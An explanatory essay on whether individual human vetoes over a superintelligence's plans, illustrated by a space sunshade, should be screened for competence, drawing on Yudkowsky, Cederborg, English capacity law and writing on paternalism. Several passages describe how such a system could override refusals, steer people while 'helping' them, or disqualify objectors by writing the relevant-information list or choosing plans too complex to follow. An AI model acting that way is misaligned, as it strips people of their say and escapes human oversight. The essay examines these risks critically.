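# Screening vetoes over a superintelligence for competence, rationality and manipulation

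## Why a veto over a superintelligence might be screened

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals people would want them to have, distinguish two uses for one. It could be a task system, which does a bounded job on instruction, or a "sovereign", which pursues an open-ended goal on its own judgment without needing approval for each step. A sovereign could change the conditions under which everybody lives, so its designers would have to decide what say each person gets.

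In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg describes how badly the familiar method of voting could go if it directed a superintelligence. He imagines an AI that must choose whatever option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, and a bloc of 51 per cent who agree about everything and would mildly like to hurt the other 49 per cent. The AI then hurts the 49 per cent as much as it can. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the plan because persecution risks civil war, but with a sovereign AI the majority would risk and sacrifice nothing.

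A veto would block that outcome, because one person's refusal is enough to stop a proposed action even if a majority supports it. But it also lets one confused person decide the matter for everyone, whereas in a vote her mistake would be only one ballot among billions.

Suppose that each of eight billion people has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a given proposal because of confusion, delusion or deceit. The chance that nobody does so is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of eight billion, which is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03 per cent. For the proposal to have at least an even chance of avoiding every such refusal, each person's chance of making one could be no more than about one in 11.5 billion. Real refusals are not independent (one rumour can reach millions), but the problem remains serious because somebody who wants to block the proposal needs to deceive only one person.

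Hence the idea of a screen, a procedure that decides whether a veto counts.

### Four objections to a sunshade

Suppose a superintelligence proposes to build a sunshade in space, which would dim sunlight slightly and halt global warming. It puts the plan to everyone on Earth. All but four people assent, meaning they agree or at least decide not to veto it.

One objector is a woman with dementia who understands the explanation as she hears it but cannot retain it, and she says no. Another is a man who believes that the shade is a weapon aimed at him. A third learned about the plan from a chatbot, run by a rival of the project, that falsely told her the dimming would end farming in her country. The last objector understands how much the light will fall and what warming will do without the shade, and he refuses because his religion forbids people to interfere with the sun.

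A sunshade is a hard case because nobody can opt out of it. A superintelligence could leave one objector's house or body alone, but it cannot dim the sun for everyone except him. Blocking the shade also harms people, because the warming continues.

Even a flawless screen would not get this shade built, because the religious objector's veto would pass it. Cederborg makes a more general argument about a rule that lets an AI take only Pareto improvements, which are actions that make someone better off and nobody worse off. He argues that in a large enough group, every conceivable action, including inaction, leaves somebody worse off, so the rule permits nothing. A veto rule is a little looser, because someone has to cast the veto, people put up with small losses, and inaction normally needs no permission. Still, if competent people would often refuse, removing the incompetent refusals changes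 very little. A screen looks worth having only where competent vetoes are rare, or where the rules limit vetoes to a narrow class of actions.

### The parts of a screen

Any screen needs a trigger, a test, an assessor, a standard of proof and a consequence.

The trigger is whatever starts an inquiry. If the assessor examines every veto, nobody is singled out. If it examines only vetoes that look strange, it questions the religious objector because of his beliefs but misses somebody whose reason is equally poor but sounds ordinary. Under either trigger, people who agree are not screened. A second woman with dementia who accepts the shade is not tested, though her decision is no better founded than the other woman's veto.

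What counts as a defect depends on the test. Mental capacity law tests for abilities such as understanding and retaining the relevant information, while other tests examine the objector's reasons or how she came to hold them. A test can catch some of the four cases and miss others. For example, a memory test catches the woman with dementia but misses the man who fears a weapon, since he may remember every word of the explanation.

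The assessor is whoever applies the test, which could be the superintelligence that proposed the shade, another AI or a panel of people. The standard of proof sets how sure the assessor must be and who has to do the proving. For the woman with dementia, either she must show that she can decide or the assessor must show that she can't.

A veto that fails the screening might have no effect. Alternatively, the assessor could give the misled woman accurate information and ask her again, or let someone who knows the woman with dementia answer on her behalf.

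### Fred and the diamond

The misled woman's refusal rests on a mistake of fact, and alignment writers have long thought about choices based on such mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A, while his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is for box B.

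Yudkowsky then lists what a helpful bystander might do. She could advise Fred to ask for the other box, open both and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond, or let him make his own mistake and learn from it. For a screen, the choice of response probably matters more than the diagnosis. Fred still makes the decision if the bystander advises him or opens the boxes, but not if she hands him box B. In the sunshade case, opening the boxes corresponds to showing the misled woman the evidence about harvests and asking her again, while handing over box B corresponds to treating her as though she had already said yes.

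Philosophers would call handing Fred box B soft paternalism, which means interfering for a person's own good only when his choice is not competent, informed and voluntary. Hard paternalism means interfering for his own good even when his choice is all three. If Fred knew where the diamond was and still wanted the empty box, making him take the diamond for his own good would be hard paternalism.

Yudkowsky rules that out between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people are too unreliable at working out what a friend would want on reflection, and too inclined by evolution to meddle in other people's lives for their supposed good. He allows that society recognises exceptions, such as between parents and children.

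Yudkowsky does not extend the rule to superintelligences. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish, then granted it because Fred angrily told it to stop arguing, would be hardly better than a murderer. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he writes, and different precautions apply. It is unclear how much of the original rule still applies. A superintelligence might be far better than a friend at predicting what Fred would want, which weakens the first reason. The second still applies if the system has acquired, from its training or its designers, a goal that Fred's refusal obstructs. Yudkowsky's example also does not show that anyone may override the religious objector to the sunshade, because the genie is granting a wish, while the objector is asking for something *not* to happen.

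### Overriding a veto for other people's benefit

Both kinds of paternalism interfere with a person for that person's own good. Discounting a veto on the sunshade is neither kind, because the purpose of the sunshade is to cool the planet for eight billion people. The woman with dementia may benefit too, but that would not be the reason for setting her refusal aside.

This makes borrowing the test from medicine slightly awkward. When doctors find that a patient cannot decide about an operation, somebody else decides for her, based on her interests or known wishes. If vetoes were screened, the same finding about someone who vetoed a plan would let other people go ahead with what they want. The finding can show that her refusal lacks the authority of a competent one, but not that the shade is worth building or that its effects on her are acceptable.

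Screening makes sense only if a sound refusal outweighs the benefit to everyone else and a defective one does not. If the benefit is enough to override even a sound refusal, the superintelligence can override all four objectors without examining any of them. If the benefit could never justify imposing the shade on someone who hasn't agreed to it, discounting the woman's refusal doesn't help, because she still hasn't agreed. The view that screening requires is coherent, and may even be the common-sense one, but a great deal then depends on how sound refusals are distinguished from defective ones.

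### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky himself proposed a different way to deal with bad decisions. He wanted the first superintelligence to act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want, where they would agree, if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would consult models of these improved people instead of giving actual people a veto, so refusals based on simple mistakes should disappear.

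Part of the method in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper resembles a screen, because it gives less weight to opposition that is "muddled". Yudkowsky calls a volition muddled when it contradicts itself. His example is Fred, who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. The weight falls by degrees, and the paper sets no point at which an objection stops counting.

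It fits some of the four objectors better than others. The misled woman drops her objection once the model of her knows about the harvests. The man who fears a weapon is a harder case, because a fixed delusion can be entirely self-consistent, and more facts may not change it. Whether the improved version of him still has the delusion depends on what the designers count as an improvement.

Yudkowsky also built in a bias towards refusals. He wrote that the AI should be slow to say "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no.'" Preventing something would take less agreement than steering humanity towards a specific future, and uncertainty about what people would want would weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't". For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He says this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake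 now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The rule appears to favour the objectors, since the shade is a large and specific intervention, though the shade's supporters could reply that halting warming is itself a way of preventing something. But Yudkowsky demoted the rule later in the same paper. He came to regard it as a feature of a pleasant world to live in, which the initial design should include only if, among other things, it did not demand "unrealistic unanimity" before people could move to better rules. He was therefore already worried in 2004 about the obstruction that makes a screen tempting.

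The woman with dementia raises a problem that better information would not solve. Yudkowsky cites infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease when he explains why he would not give each individual her own extrapolated wish. Their individual volitions, once extrapolated, might be too simple to include a wish for rescue as most people would understand it. Extrapolating an infant's volition might lead to a strange "super-infant" and never to an adult. He thinks the moral answer is not obvious and leaves it to humanity's collective volition, partly because a collective arrangement could later hand power to individuals, while an individual one would be stuck with the programmers' ground rules. This matters for a screen because "what would she want if she were well?" may have no single answer. "Well" could mean as she was before her illness or as she is now with her memory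 repaired, and the two versions of her might disagree about the sun.

Yudkowsky came close to rejecting screens when a reader asked whether the wisest volitions should count for more. He strongly disliked the suggestion, saying it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and argued that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into the system would be taking over the world by proxy. A competence screen is an extreme form of such weighting, because it gives some people's refusals no weight at all. His objection only partly applies to competence screens, since a test of whether someone can retain an explanation is much less partisan than a test of whether she is wise. It applies more strongly as the test moves from memory towards the quality of a person's reasons.

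### The Last Judge

The 2004 paper considers giving one person a veto. Yudkowsky's "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the outcome the AI had worked out and decide only whether to proceed or stop. He doubts that even a good judge would judge well. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have recoiled from much of it, and Yudkowsky expects a good future to contain something that horrifies people today. He considers ten hard questions that such a judge might face and does not expect to get them all right himself. He leaves open whether the design would need a judge at all.

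The Last Judge is a kind of screened veto, in which the designers pick a competent person in advance and then take that person's answer as final. This is feasible for one judge but would not work for eight billion objectors. Cederborg describes a variant that gives the veto to an extrapolated version of the judge, and points out that the designers, who have not been improved themselves, must still define what counts as an improvement. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he argues that such a safeguard does not make it less urgent to work out which goal to give the AI.

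Yudkowsky is more cautious about the whole scheme in his later notes, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment and mathematics. He no longer recommends it for the first advanced AI, which he thinks should be a task system. He keeps the single human check, but the volunteer might sit in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to tailor the result.

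The notes exclude nobody for incompetence. The AI extrapolates everyone, including very young children and members of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky's reasons are partly moral, because ignoring powerless living people would be nasty, and partly practical, because "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on.

He does propose one filter. Extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the project may reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they do, the AI tries again, leaving out any decision process that would not care about other people's welfare if given unchecked power. This filter screens for motive, and nothing in the sunshade story suggests that any of the four objectors would fail it. It would exclude a lucid person who blocks the shade out of spite, even though that person would pass every test of competence.

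A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 shows how much leverage such a person can have. In one version of the scheme, delegates for each person bargain on the assumption that, if talks fail, a randomly chosen individual will dictate the outcome. Cederborg noticed that this rewards malice. If 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted to create hell for everyone else, the rest would concede almost anything to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to abandon that assumption. A universal veto gives each holder a weaker form of this leverage, because they can threaten only to keep things as they are. When the status quo is dangerous warming, others might still concede a lot to avoid it, and a competence screen would not remove that leverage.

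### Cederborg's proposal

Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about *her* the AI adopts. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer Dave to be different, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one with Cederborg's feature would leave him alone. Cederborg considers the feature necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient.

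In the discussion under an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he sketches how the rule might read for a man called Steve. The AI would take a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. As worded, the first condition allows a good deal of paternalism, including hard paternalism. If Dave's neighbours were worried about his joints, their wish to change him might qualify without his approval.

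Neither version is a veto over actions. The wish to cool the planet is not about any of the four objectors in particular, so on the most natural reading none of them could use Cederborg's rule to stop the shade. This narrowness is an advantage because a confused person's refusal would mostly protect that person and would seldom block everyone else. A commenter on the earlier post wanted a rule closer to a true veto, which would forbid any outcome containing a person who does not consent to being there. Cederborg replied that these constraints would remove some bad outcomes but still give Steve no real say over what the AI wants for him.

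In his main post, Cederborg does not say whether Steve keeps his influence if he refuses because of dementia or delusion, because he cannot understand the decision, or because somebody has lied to him about it. Yudkowsky's two texts contain no test for such problems in actual refusals either, since extrapolation is supposed to make one unnecessary. Cederborg raises a related problem in a reply to a reader. He warns against relying on an obedient AI to explain proposals to its human overseers, because its designers would first have to define "explanation" and "understanding", and could get them wrong. Screening objectors for whether they have understood the sunshade depends on the same two definitions.

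## Testing whether the objector is able to decide

Doctors and social workers in England and Wales decide whose refusals count by applying the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under the Act, an adult's decision stands unless she lacks capacity, meaning the ability to make that particular decision at the time she has to make it. This test is a natural starting point for screening vetoes over a superintelligence, because judges have spent nearly twenty years working out what each part of it means. But applying it to those vetoes would stretch it well beyond its original purpose, since Parliament wrote it for decisions about operations, care placements and bank accounts.

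In the 1990s the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered three ways of defining incapacity. Lord Stephens describes them in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a UK Supreme Court judgment about an autistic man's capacity to decide about sex. An assessor could judge people by the outcome they choose, so the religious objector to the sunshade would fail if she found his reason absurd. She could judge them by status, so anyone diagnosed with dementia would fail. Or she could judge them by function, the approach Parliament broadly chose, and ask whether this person can go through the steps of making this decision.

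The powers in the Act generally cover only people aged sixteen or over. A veto held by everyone on Earth would need some other rule for children.

### Before the assessor tests anybody

The law presumes that every adult has capacity, and whoever claims otherwise has to prove it. In the sunshade case, that burden would fall on the superintelligence or the people who want the shade. All four objectors therefore start with valid vetoes.

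In *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (2025), an unofficial guide for practitioners, Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen quote an appeal judgment that nobody may use the presumption of capacity to avoid assessing someone whose capacity is in legitimate doubt. So a good reason for doubt triggers an inquiry. The man who fears a weapon would probably give such a reason as soon as he explained himself. The woman with dementia might give one too, but her diagnosis could only be a reason to look further, because an assessor may not infer incapacity merely from a person's condition, age or appearance.

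Under the next requirement, a duty to help, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help her have failed. If the challenger can't show that those steps were taken, the challenge fails. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give modest examples, such as finding a comfortable setting or bringing in an expert to help the person express her views. A superintelligence could do far more, such as talking to the woman with dementia for weeks, in her own dialect, at whatever hour she is most alert, and redrawing the diagrams until she understood one. Since the duty covers whatever is practicable, it would presumably grow with the helper's ability, and far fewer people might fail the test.

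A helper this good could also steer her. Guidance from NICE, the body that advises the health service on good practice, says that support must not include trying to persuade or coerce someone into a particular decision. Even a well-meaning helper can find this hard to avoid. In September 2026, Parliament was considering an assisted dying bill that would carry over the duty to help, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) warns that helping a person become able to decide to end her life could turn, even inadvertently, into helping her reach that decision.

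There is also a limit to how much support a person can rely on and still be making their own decision. Ruck Keene and colleagues quote a 2025 judgment by Mr Justice Cobb about a person who could make a sound decision only inside a continuous and largely compulsory framework of protections and restrictions. He held that such a decision lacks the quality of self-determination. Nobody would be confining the woman with dementia, but if she could follow the case for the shade only while the system supplied each sentence, a court might similarly doubt that the decision was hers, whether she said yes or no.

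Under the third principle, an assessor may not treat somebody as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". According to the official notes, this protects irrational or eccentric decisions, and the religious objector's veto clearly benefits. But the word "merely" means an assessor may still treat a strange decision as a reason to investigate, as long as its strangeness isn't her only reason for finding the person unable to decide.

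*From Best Interests to Better Interests* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, describes Parliament's debates over a narrower rule. David Lammy, then a junior minister, argued that everyone has done things their family thought unwise, and that people with impaired capacity should have the same chance to express their individuality. Parliament rejected an amendment from Lord Brennan that would have made exceptions for any decision that a doctor or court found "wholly irrational" and for decisions against the public interest, including where "innocent third parties" needed protection. Either exception might have applied to the religious objector.

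### The four abilities

Under the Act, a person is able to make a decision only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision.

Understanding is the easiest test for the sunshade objectors to pass. They only need to understand an explanation in simple language or pictures, and all four can do that.

The woman with dementia may pass even the test of retention. Retaining the information for a short period can be enough, and according to the *Explanatory Notes* "short" means long enough to make the decision. If she remembers the explanation for five minutes and then says no, she has arguably done all that the law requires. But if the rules of the veto make objectors confirm their refusal a month later, someone will have to explain everything to her again, and she might then answer differently. The screen's designers could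 therefore decide whether she passes just by setting its timetable.

The man who fears a weapon may repeat the whole explanation and still fail to use or weigh it. Lord Stephens notes in *JB* that a person can understand the nature and effects of a decision while a mental disability prevents him from using that understanding. The man seems to fit this description if he treats each fact about the climate as more proof of the plot. The religious objector is also unmoved by the facts, but he can weigh the warming and thinks that obedience to God outweighs it. An assessor would struggle to tell the two men apart from their answers alone, since each hears the evidence and says that it changes nothing.

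Parliament meant very few people to fail on the fourth ability, communication. Someone who can only blink for yes or no still has it. Ruck Keene and colleagues add that courts have also applied this ground to people who cannot express a stable preference, because the assessor then cannot tell what the person's real choice is. This could apply to the woman with dementia if she refuses the shade before lunch and accepts it afterwards.

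The misled woman passes every part of the test. The Act asks whether she is *able* to understand the truth about farming when somebody explains it, and she is. If she hears the explanation and still trusts the chatbot more, she has judged her sources badly, but she does not lack capacity.

### Impairment and proof

A person who lacks one of the four abilities fails the Act's test only if an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain is the cause. Dementia, psychiatric illness, brain damage and even temporary confusion from a toxin can qualify, but being misled or devout cannot. If one man thinks the shade is a weapon because he has a psychotic illness, and another thinks so because his government has secretly tested weapons on its citizens before, only the first can lose his veto under this test.

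The requirement becomes stranger when the proposal comes from a superintelligence. Suppose the full case for the shade depends on climate modelling that no human can follow. A healthy physicist who gets lost in it keeps her veto, since no impairment explains her failure. A man with a learning disability should keep his too, because he would have got lost even without the disability, but an assessor could easily blame the diagnosis. The requirement protects most people from a test that is too hard for any human, but leaves people with illnesses and disabilities as the only ones who can fail it. Dropping it would treat the physicist and the man alike, but would let the superintelligence disqualify nearly everybody.

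The assessor may set a refusal aside only if she finds incapacity on the balance of probabilities, so being 51 per cent sure is enough. That standard doesn't rise with the stakes, although the Act's official Code of Practice treats understanding as "even more important" when the consequences are grave.

The statutory test was still in its original form in August 2026, but the Code, which the government published in 2007 and has never updated, is badly out of date. It tells assessors to look for an impairment first, whereas the Supreme Court held in *JB* that they must first ask whether the person can make the decision and only then ask why not. The court's order is better for a screen because nobody would begin by searching the objectors' medical records. A revised draft of the Code from 2022 was never adopted. The government promised a new consultation in October 2025, but according to Mental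 Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the scope and timing of a final Code were still unclear. In June 2026 another Supreme Court ruling allowed some people who lack capacity to give valid consent to confinement in care, but only for the purposes of the right to liberty. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, confirmed that the requirements of the Act had not changed.

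### *A Local Authority v JB*

All four abilities depend on what counts as "the information relevant to the decision". Somebody has to decide that, and the case of JB shows how much their choice can affect the result.

JB was a 38-year-old man with autism, and with brain damage that doctors attributed to severe epilepsy. He lived in supported accommodation, and his care plan required one-to-one supervision whenever he went out. He badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood how sex works, what it can lead to, how contraception helps, and that he could refuse. But in every session with Susan Thrift, the psychologist who assessed him, he maintained that a woman who had said yes could not change her mind partway through. She believed there would be a high risk that he would commit a sexual assault if he were unsupported in the community.

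The first judge, in 2019, considered whether JB had capacity to *consent to* sexual relations. She found that he did, because in her view the relevant information did not include the other person's consent. JB himself had not changed by 2020, but the Court of Appeal asked instead whether he had capacity to *engage in* sexual relations, because he wanted to initiate sex and nobody was proposing it to him. On that question, he obviously needed to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must go on consenting throughout. On the available evidence, he could not understand this.

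The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal in 2021. John McKendrick, JB's barrister, had argued that the Act exists to protect the person whose capacity is in doubt and that the criminal law protects the public. Lord Stephens rejected this. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision, and he held that these can include consequences for other people. In JB's case, that meant harm to women he might assault as well as the prison sentence he might serve. The court made no final finding about JB's capacity and sent the case back for a judge to consider the point properly. A finding of incapacity would rule out sex for JB altogether, because nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf.

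McKendrick also argued that the courts were setting JB up to fail. He said the concept of consent was too broad and vague for people with JB's difficulties, and cited a handbook for judges that lists eight ways of proving its absence. Respond, a charity that supports people with learning disabilities and autism, complained of "an elevated abstract test". Lord Stephens answered that JB didn't need to know any of the legal detail. He needed to understand only that the other person must be able to agree and must actually agree the whole time, which everyone who has sex has to think about. More generally, courts must not require people with impairments to foresee more consequences, or to carry out a more refined analysis, than people of full capacity do.

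This reply seems right about JB, because the idea he lacked is simple and lacking it could lead to rape. It is less convincing as a reply to the charge of unequal treatment, which McKendrick raised under the United Nations disability convention. Lord Stephens said that the same requirement applies to everyone in society. In a sense it does, but a man with no impairment who shared JB's opinion about changing one's mind would still have capacity under the Act, and the law would have to restrain him by other means.

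### Who writes the list

The designers of a sunshade screen would face the same choice of wording. If they ask each person whether she is willing to live under a slightly dimmer sky, she needs to know how much dimmer it will be, what she will notice, and that she may refuse. The woman with dementia could probably hold that in mind for a few minutes. If they ask whether humanity should stop global warming by this method, she also needs to know about floods and harvests in other countries, what happens if the shade breaks, and the alternatives. The woman with dementia would almost certainly fail that test, and so would many of the people who assented.

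The wording of the list can also make disagreement look like incapacity. If the list includes "the shade will not harm farming", the misled woman appears not to have understood something. If the entry is instead "the designers *predict* that the shade will not harm farming", she can understand it and still disbelieve the prediction. Attributing claims to the people who make them also helps the man who fears a weapon. He might still fail to use or weigh the information, but the assessor couldn't fail him simply for rejecting the official account.

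In JB's case, no single party controlled the list of what he had to understand. Opposing barristers argued about it in open court, two charities made submissions to the final appeal, and three levels of court gave reasons. Such lists can still grow. Legal 500's *Local Authority View* (2026) reports a later case about capacity for sexual relations in which the issues included recognising the age of consent. Even a sensible addition like this gives people one more thing they can fail to understand. A superintelligence that wrote its own list could decide roughly how many objectors would pass before examining any of them.

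Lord Stephens's limit offers objectors some protection, because an assessor who followed it could not expect an objector to consider more than people of full capacity typically do. People do not ordinarily make decisions about sunshades, but the assessor could compare her with the people who assented. If the typical supporter spent four minutes on the question and knew only that the shade would cool the planet, an objector should need to know no more than that. A screen built this way would be fair to objectors, but it would largely fail at its purpose because it would let many poorly founded vetoes through.

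### Refusing for oneself and refusing for everyone

A patient who refuses an operation decides about his own body. Lord Stephens describes the right to make an unwise decision as a right to suffer the consequences and learn from them. Someone who vetoes the sunshade may suffer some of the consequences, but billions of other people suffer them too.

Some vetoes closely resemble the patient's. Suppose that the superintelligence offers to restore the memory of the woman with dementia by altering her brain, and she says no. Her refusal may sadden her family, but it doesn't alter anyone else's brain or deprive anyone else of treatment. Letting a confused refusal stand would leave her ill, which is a serious loss, but wrongly discounting a sound one would mean altering her brain against her will. The medical analogy holds here, and it favours a strong presumption of capacity and a short list of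 relevant information: what the treatment would do to her and what will happen without it. The list does not include what other people would like her to be. Likewise, Cederborg's Dave, whose neighbours want him to stop liking his knuckle-cracking, should not have to show that he has considered their feelings.

Her refusal would still matter if she were found to lack capacity. English law would then consider her best interests, and judges take continuing resistance seriously. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) describes the case of BW, a woman who was objecting to her confinement as loudly and often as her condition allowed. Judge Hilder called this "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

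The veto on the sunshade is harder. Under *JB*, consequences for other people count as relevant information, so it seems an objector must be able to understand that if she blocks the shade, the warming will continue for everybody. That is fair, but it makes the test only slightly more demanding, because it adds one simple item to the list.

But the parallel with *JB* is limited. JB wanted to do something to other people, while the objectors want to prevent something from being done to them and everyone else. Lord Stephens drew a similar distinction, in remarks that don't bind later courts. Someone who initiates sex must understand that the other person has to consent, whereas someone responding to another person's proposal need not understand this to have capacity to consent. In the sunshade story, the superintelligence and its supporters are making the proposal, so if anyone has to understand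 that other people's agreement matters, it is those who said yes. *JB* therefore supports testing assents at least as much as testing vetoes, and a screen that examines only objectors tests the wrong people.

The unwise-decision rule also looks vulnerable, since it is partly meant to leave people free to make their own mistakes, and a mistaken veto affects everyone. But it is also meant to stop assessors from treating disagreement as a symptom of mental impairment, which matters more when the veto binds everyone. A surgeon loses little if a patient refuses an operation, but if one woman's refusal is keeping the planet hot, nearly everybody has a motive to find something wrong with her mind.

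Lord Brennan's failed amendment had two separate grounds, that the decision was wholly irrational and that innocent third parties needed protection. The second does not concern the decider's state of mind. If one person's power to keep the planet warming is intolerable, the designers can say so and limit the veto for everyone, including the lucid religious objector. Stretching the capacity test to get the same result would take the power only from people who are ill or disabled, and would present a judgment about other people's interests as a finding about theirs.

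People can disagree about which of the two kinds a veto belongs to. The religious objector can truthfully say that the shade is being imposed on *him*, because he has to live under it, and its supporters can truthfully say that he is deciding for eight billion people. As with "consenting to" and "engaging in", whoever picks the description gains an advantage. A more neutral test is whether the superintelligence could go ahead with everyone else and leave the objector out. It cannot leave anyone out of the shade, but it could leave out Dave, or the woman who refuses to have her memory restored, and their refusals should get the same protection as a patient's.

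## How high to set the bar when the assessor is far more intelligent

In *JB*, Lord Stephens said that courts must not ask people with impairments to do better than people of full capacity. That sets the bar by what ordinary adults can manage. A superintelligence might see no reason to keep that standard, since the gap in understanding between the woman with dementia and a climate scientist could look small compared with the gap between the scientist and itself.

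### Relative and threshold competence

The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked a human version of this question in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979), about people with what doctors now call mild intellectual disability. Other adults restricted these people's freedom to do things like sign contracts, on the ground that they weren't intelligent enough to manage their own affairs. Wikler asked what "enough" could mean, given that intelligence comes in degrees and nearly everyone has less than somebody else.

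Competence, the philosophers' usual word for capacity, could be relative. If so, a woman of average intelligence may supervise a man with a mild disability because she would decide much better than he does. But a gifted person may then supervise her for the same reason. Few people of average intelligence who like the first arrangement would accept the second.

Alternatively, competence is a threshold. Signing a lease takes a certain amount of intelligence, and having more doesn't make a person more competent to sign. The average woman and the gifted person are then equally competent because both are above the threshold, while the disabled man is below it. This view is more comfortable for average people, but someone must choose the threshold, and average people have chosen one that they pass, which is some reason to doubt that they chose it impartially.

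If a superintelligence applied the relative standard to the sunshade, it could find everybody incompetent, including the climate scientist and all the people who assented. No veto would count, so it wouldn't need a screen. Under the threshold standard, the religious objector's veto stands if he understands the sunshade well enough to decide about it, however much better the system understands it.

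*Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a similar limit against Wikler. It argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let people with enhanced minds do the same to everyone else. This requires a threshold of competence that ordinary people still meet however intelligent others become.

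*Epistocratic Paternalism*, whose title refers to political rule by the wise, takes a mixed view. It suggests that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone, but that doing so may be justified if her competence is low enough and the other party would do *enough* better. A superintelligence would presumably meet the second condition nearly every time, so the justification would depend on whether her competence was low enough, which is the threshold question again. Appealing to rights doesn't avoid this question. As the philosopher David Estlund points out, even a right against paternalism that rests on a person's sovereignty over herself is limited by her competence.

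Somebody has to draw a line, and Bill Glod, in *Soft Paternalism*, an essay written for libertarians, thinks age makes a better one than intelligence. Age is simple to measure, while people dispute endlessly what intelligence is and how it affects decisions. Age also suits a screen because an assessor cannot change it. But an age limit would let through all four objectors to the sunshade. Glod also expects that if officials could supervise people below some minimum of competence, agencies and firms that stood to gain would push to raise the minimum until it caught people of normal intelligence. The sunshade's supporters would have a similar incentive to raise it.

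### The farm and the city

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the ability of the person, and Wikler argues that society sets the difficulty. In *Future Incompetence*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) quotes a later chapter in which Wikler describes people with mild or moderate disabilities who do not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. Their minds are the same, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself, so people who could cope with the farm become incompetent there. The majority then takes away some of their rights to protect them from dangers it created for them.

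Wikler accepts that keeping life as simple as it is on a farm would make people who do well in the city worse off, and he does not conclude that everyone is entitled to that simplicity. He also denies that there is a natural right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. He then asks whether people with engineered intelligence would be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes."

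Hanson uses this to test paternalists. He asks whether people who think their superior minds entitle them to run other people's lives would let enhanced people run their own. Some would happily say yes, so the test does not refute paternalism. The question is still useful to the designers of a screen, who are likely to imagine themselves passing that screen.

A superintelligence could keep people from qualifying for a veto, without taking away any of their rights, by choosing plans too complex for them to understand. Suppose it can build either of two sunshades. One is a single disc that dims the sun by a fixed amount. The other is a swarm of ten thousand mirrors that it re-aims every minute to trade rainfall in one region against frost in another, and that cools the planet slightly more cheaply. Most adults could understand the disc well enough to object to it, but almost nobody could follow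 the swarm. If the system proposes the swarm and then tests whether objectors understand it, its choice of design has disqualified almost all of them.

Wikler's reason for sometimes accepting the city is weaker here. When people keep their institutions simple, clever people lose out and less clever people benefit. With the disc, much the same people lose a little efficiency and keep the ability to judge what is happening to them, and it seems reasonable to let them make that trade. A screen's designers could therefore require the superintelligence to propose the simplest version that works, or at least to show people what they would lose with a simpler version.

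### Mill's exception for whole peoples

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society may restrict an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. This is liberalism's best-known rule against paternalism. A few lines later he excludes children from the rule, and then what he calls backward societies, which he thinks are in their "nonage", an old legal term for being under age. He considers despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. Mill had worked for decades for the East India Company, which governed much of India, so the question was a practical one for him.

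According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, Mill's exceptions apply when something impairs a person's decision and the decision would have bad consequences. An assessor that knew far more than any human could easily claim to find both conditions in humanity as a whole. Mill's own threshold is whether people have become capable of improvement through free and equal discussion. Humans meet it if that means discussion with one another, but it is hard to see how discussion with a superintelligence could be equal.

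The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, argues that a difference in capacities explains less than people assume about why adults may overrule children but not each other. If the bad results of a child's choice justify stopping her, the same results seem to justify stopping an adult. A superintelligence could use that argument to justify overruling nearly all adults.

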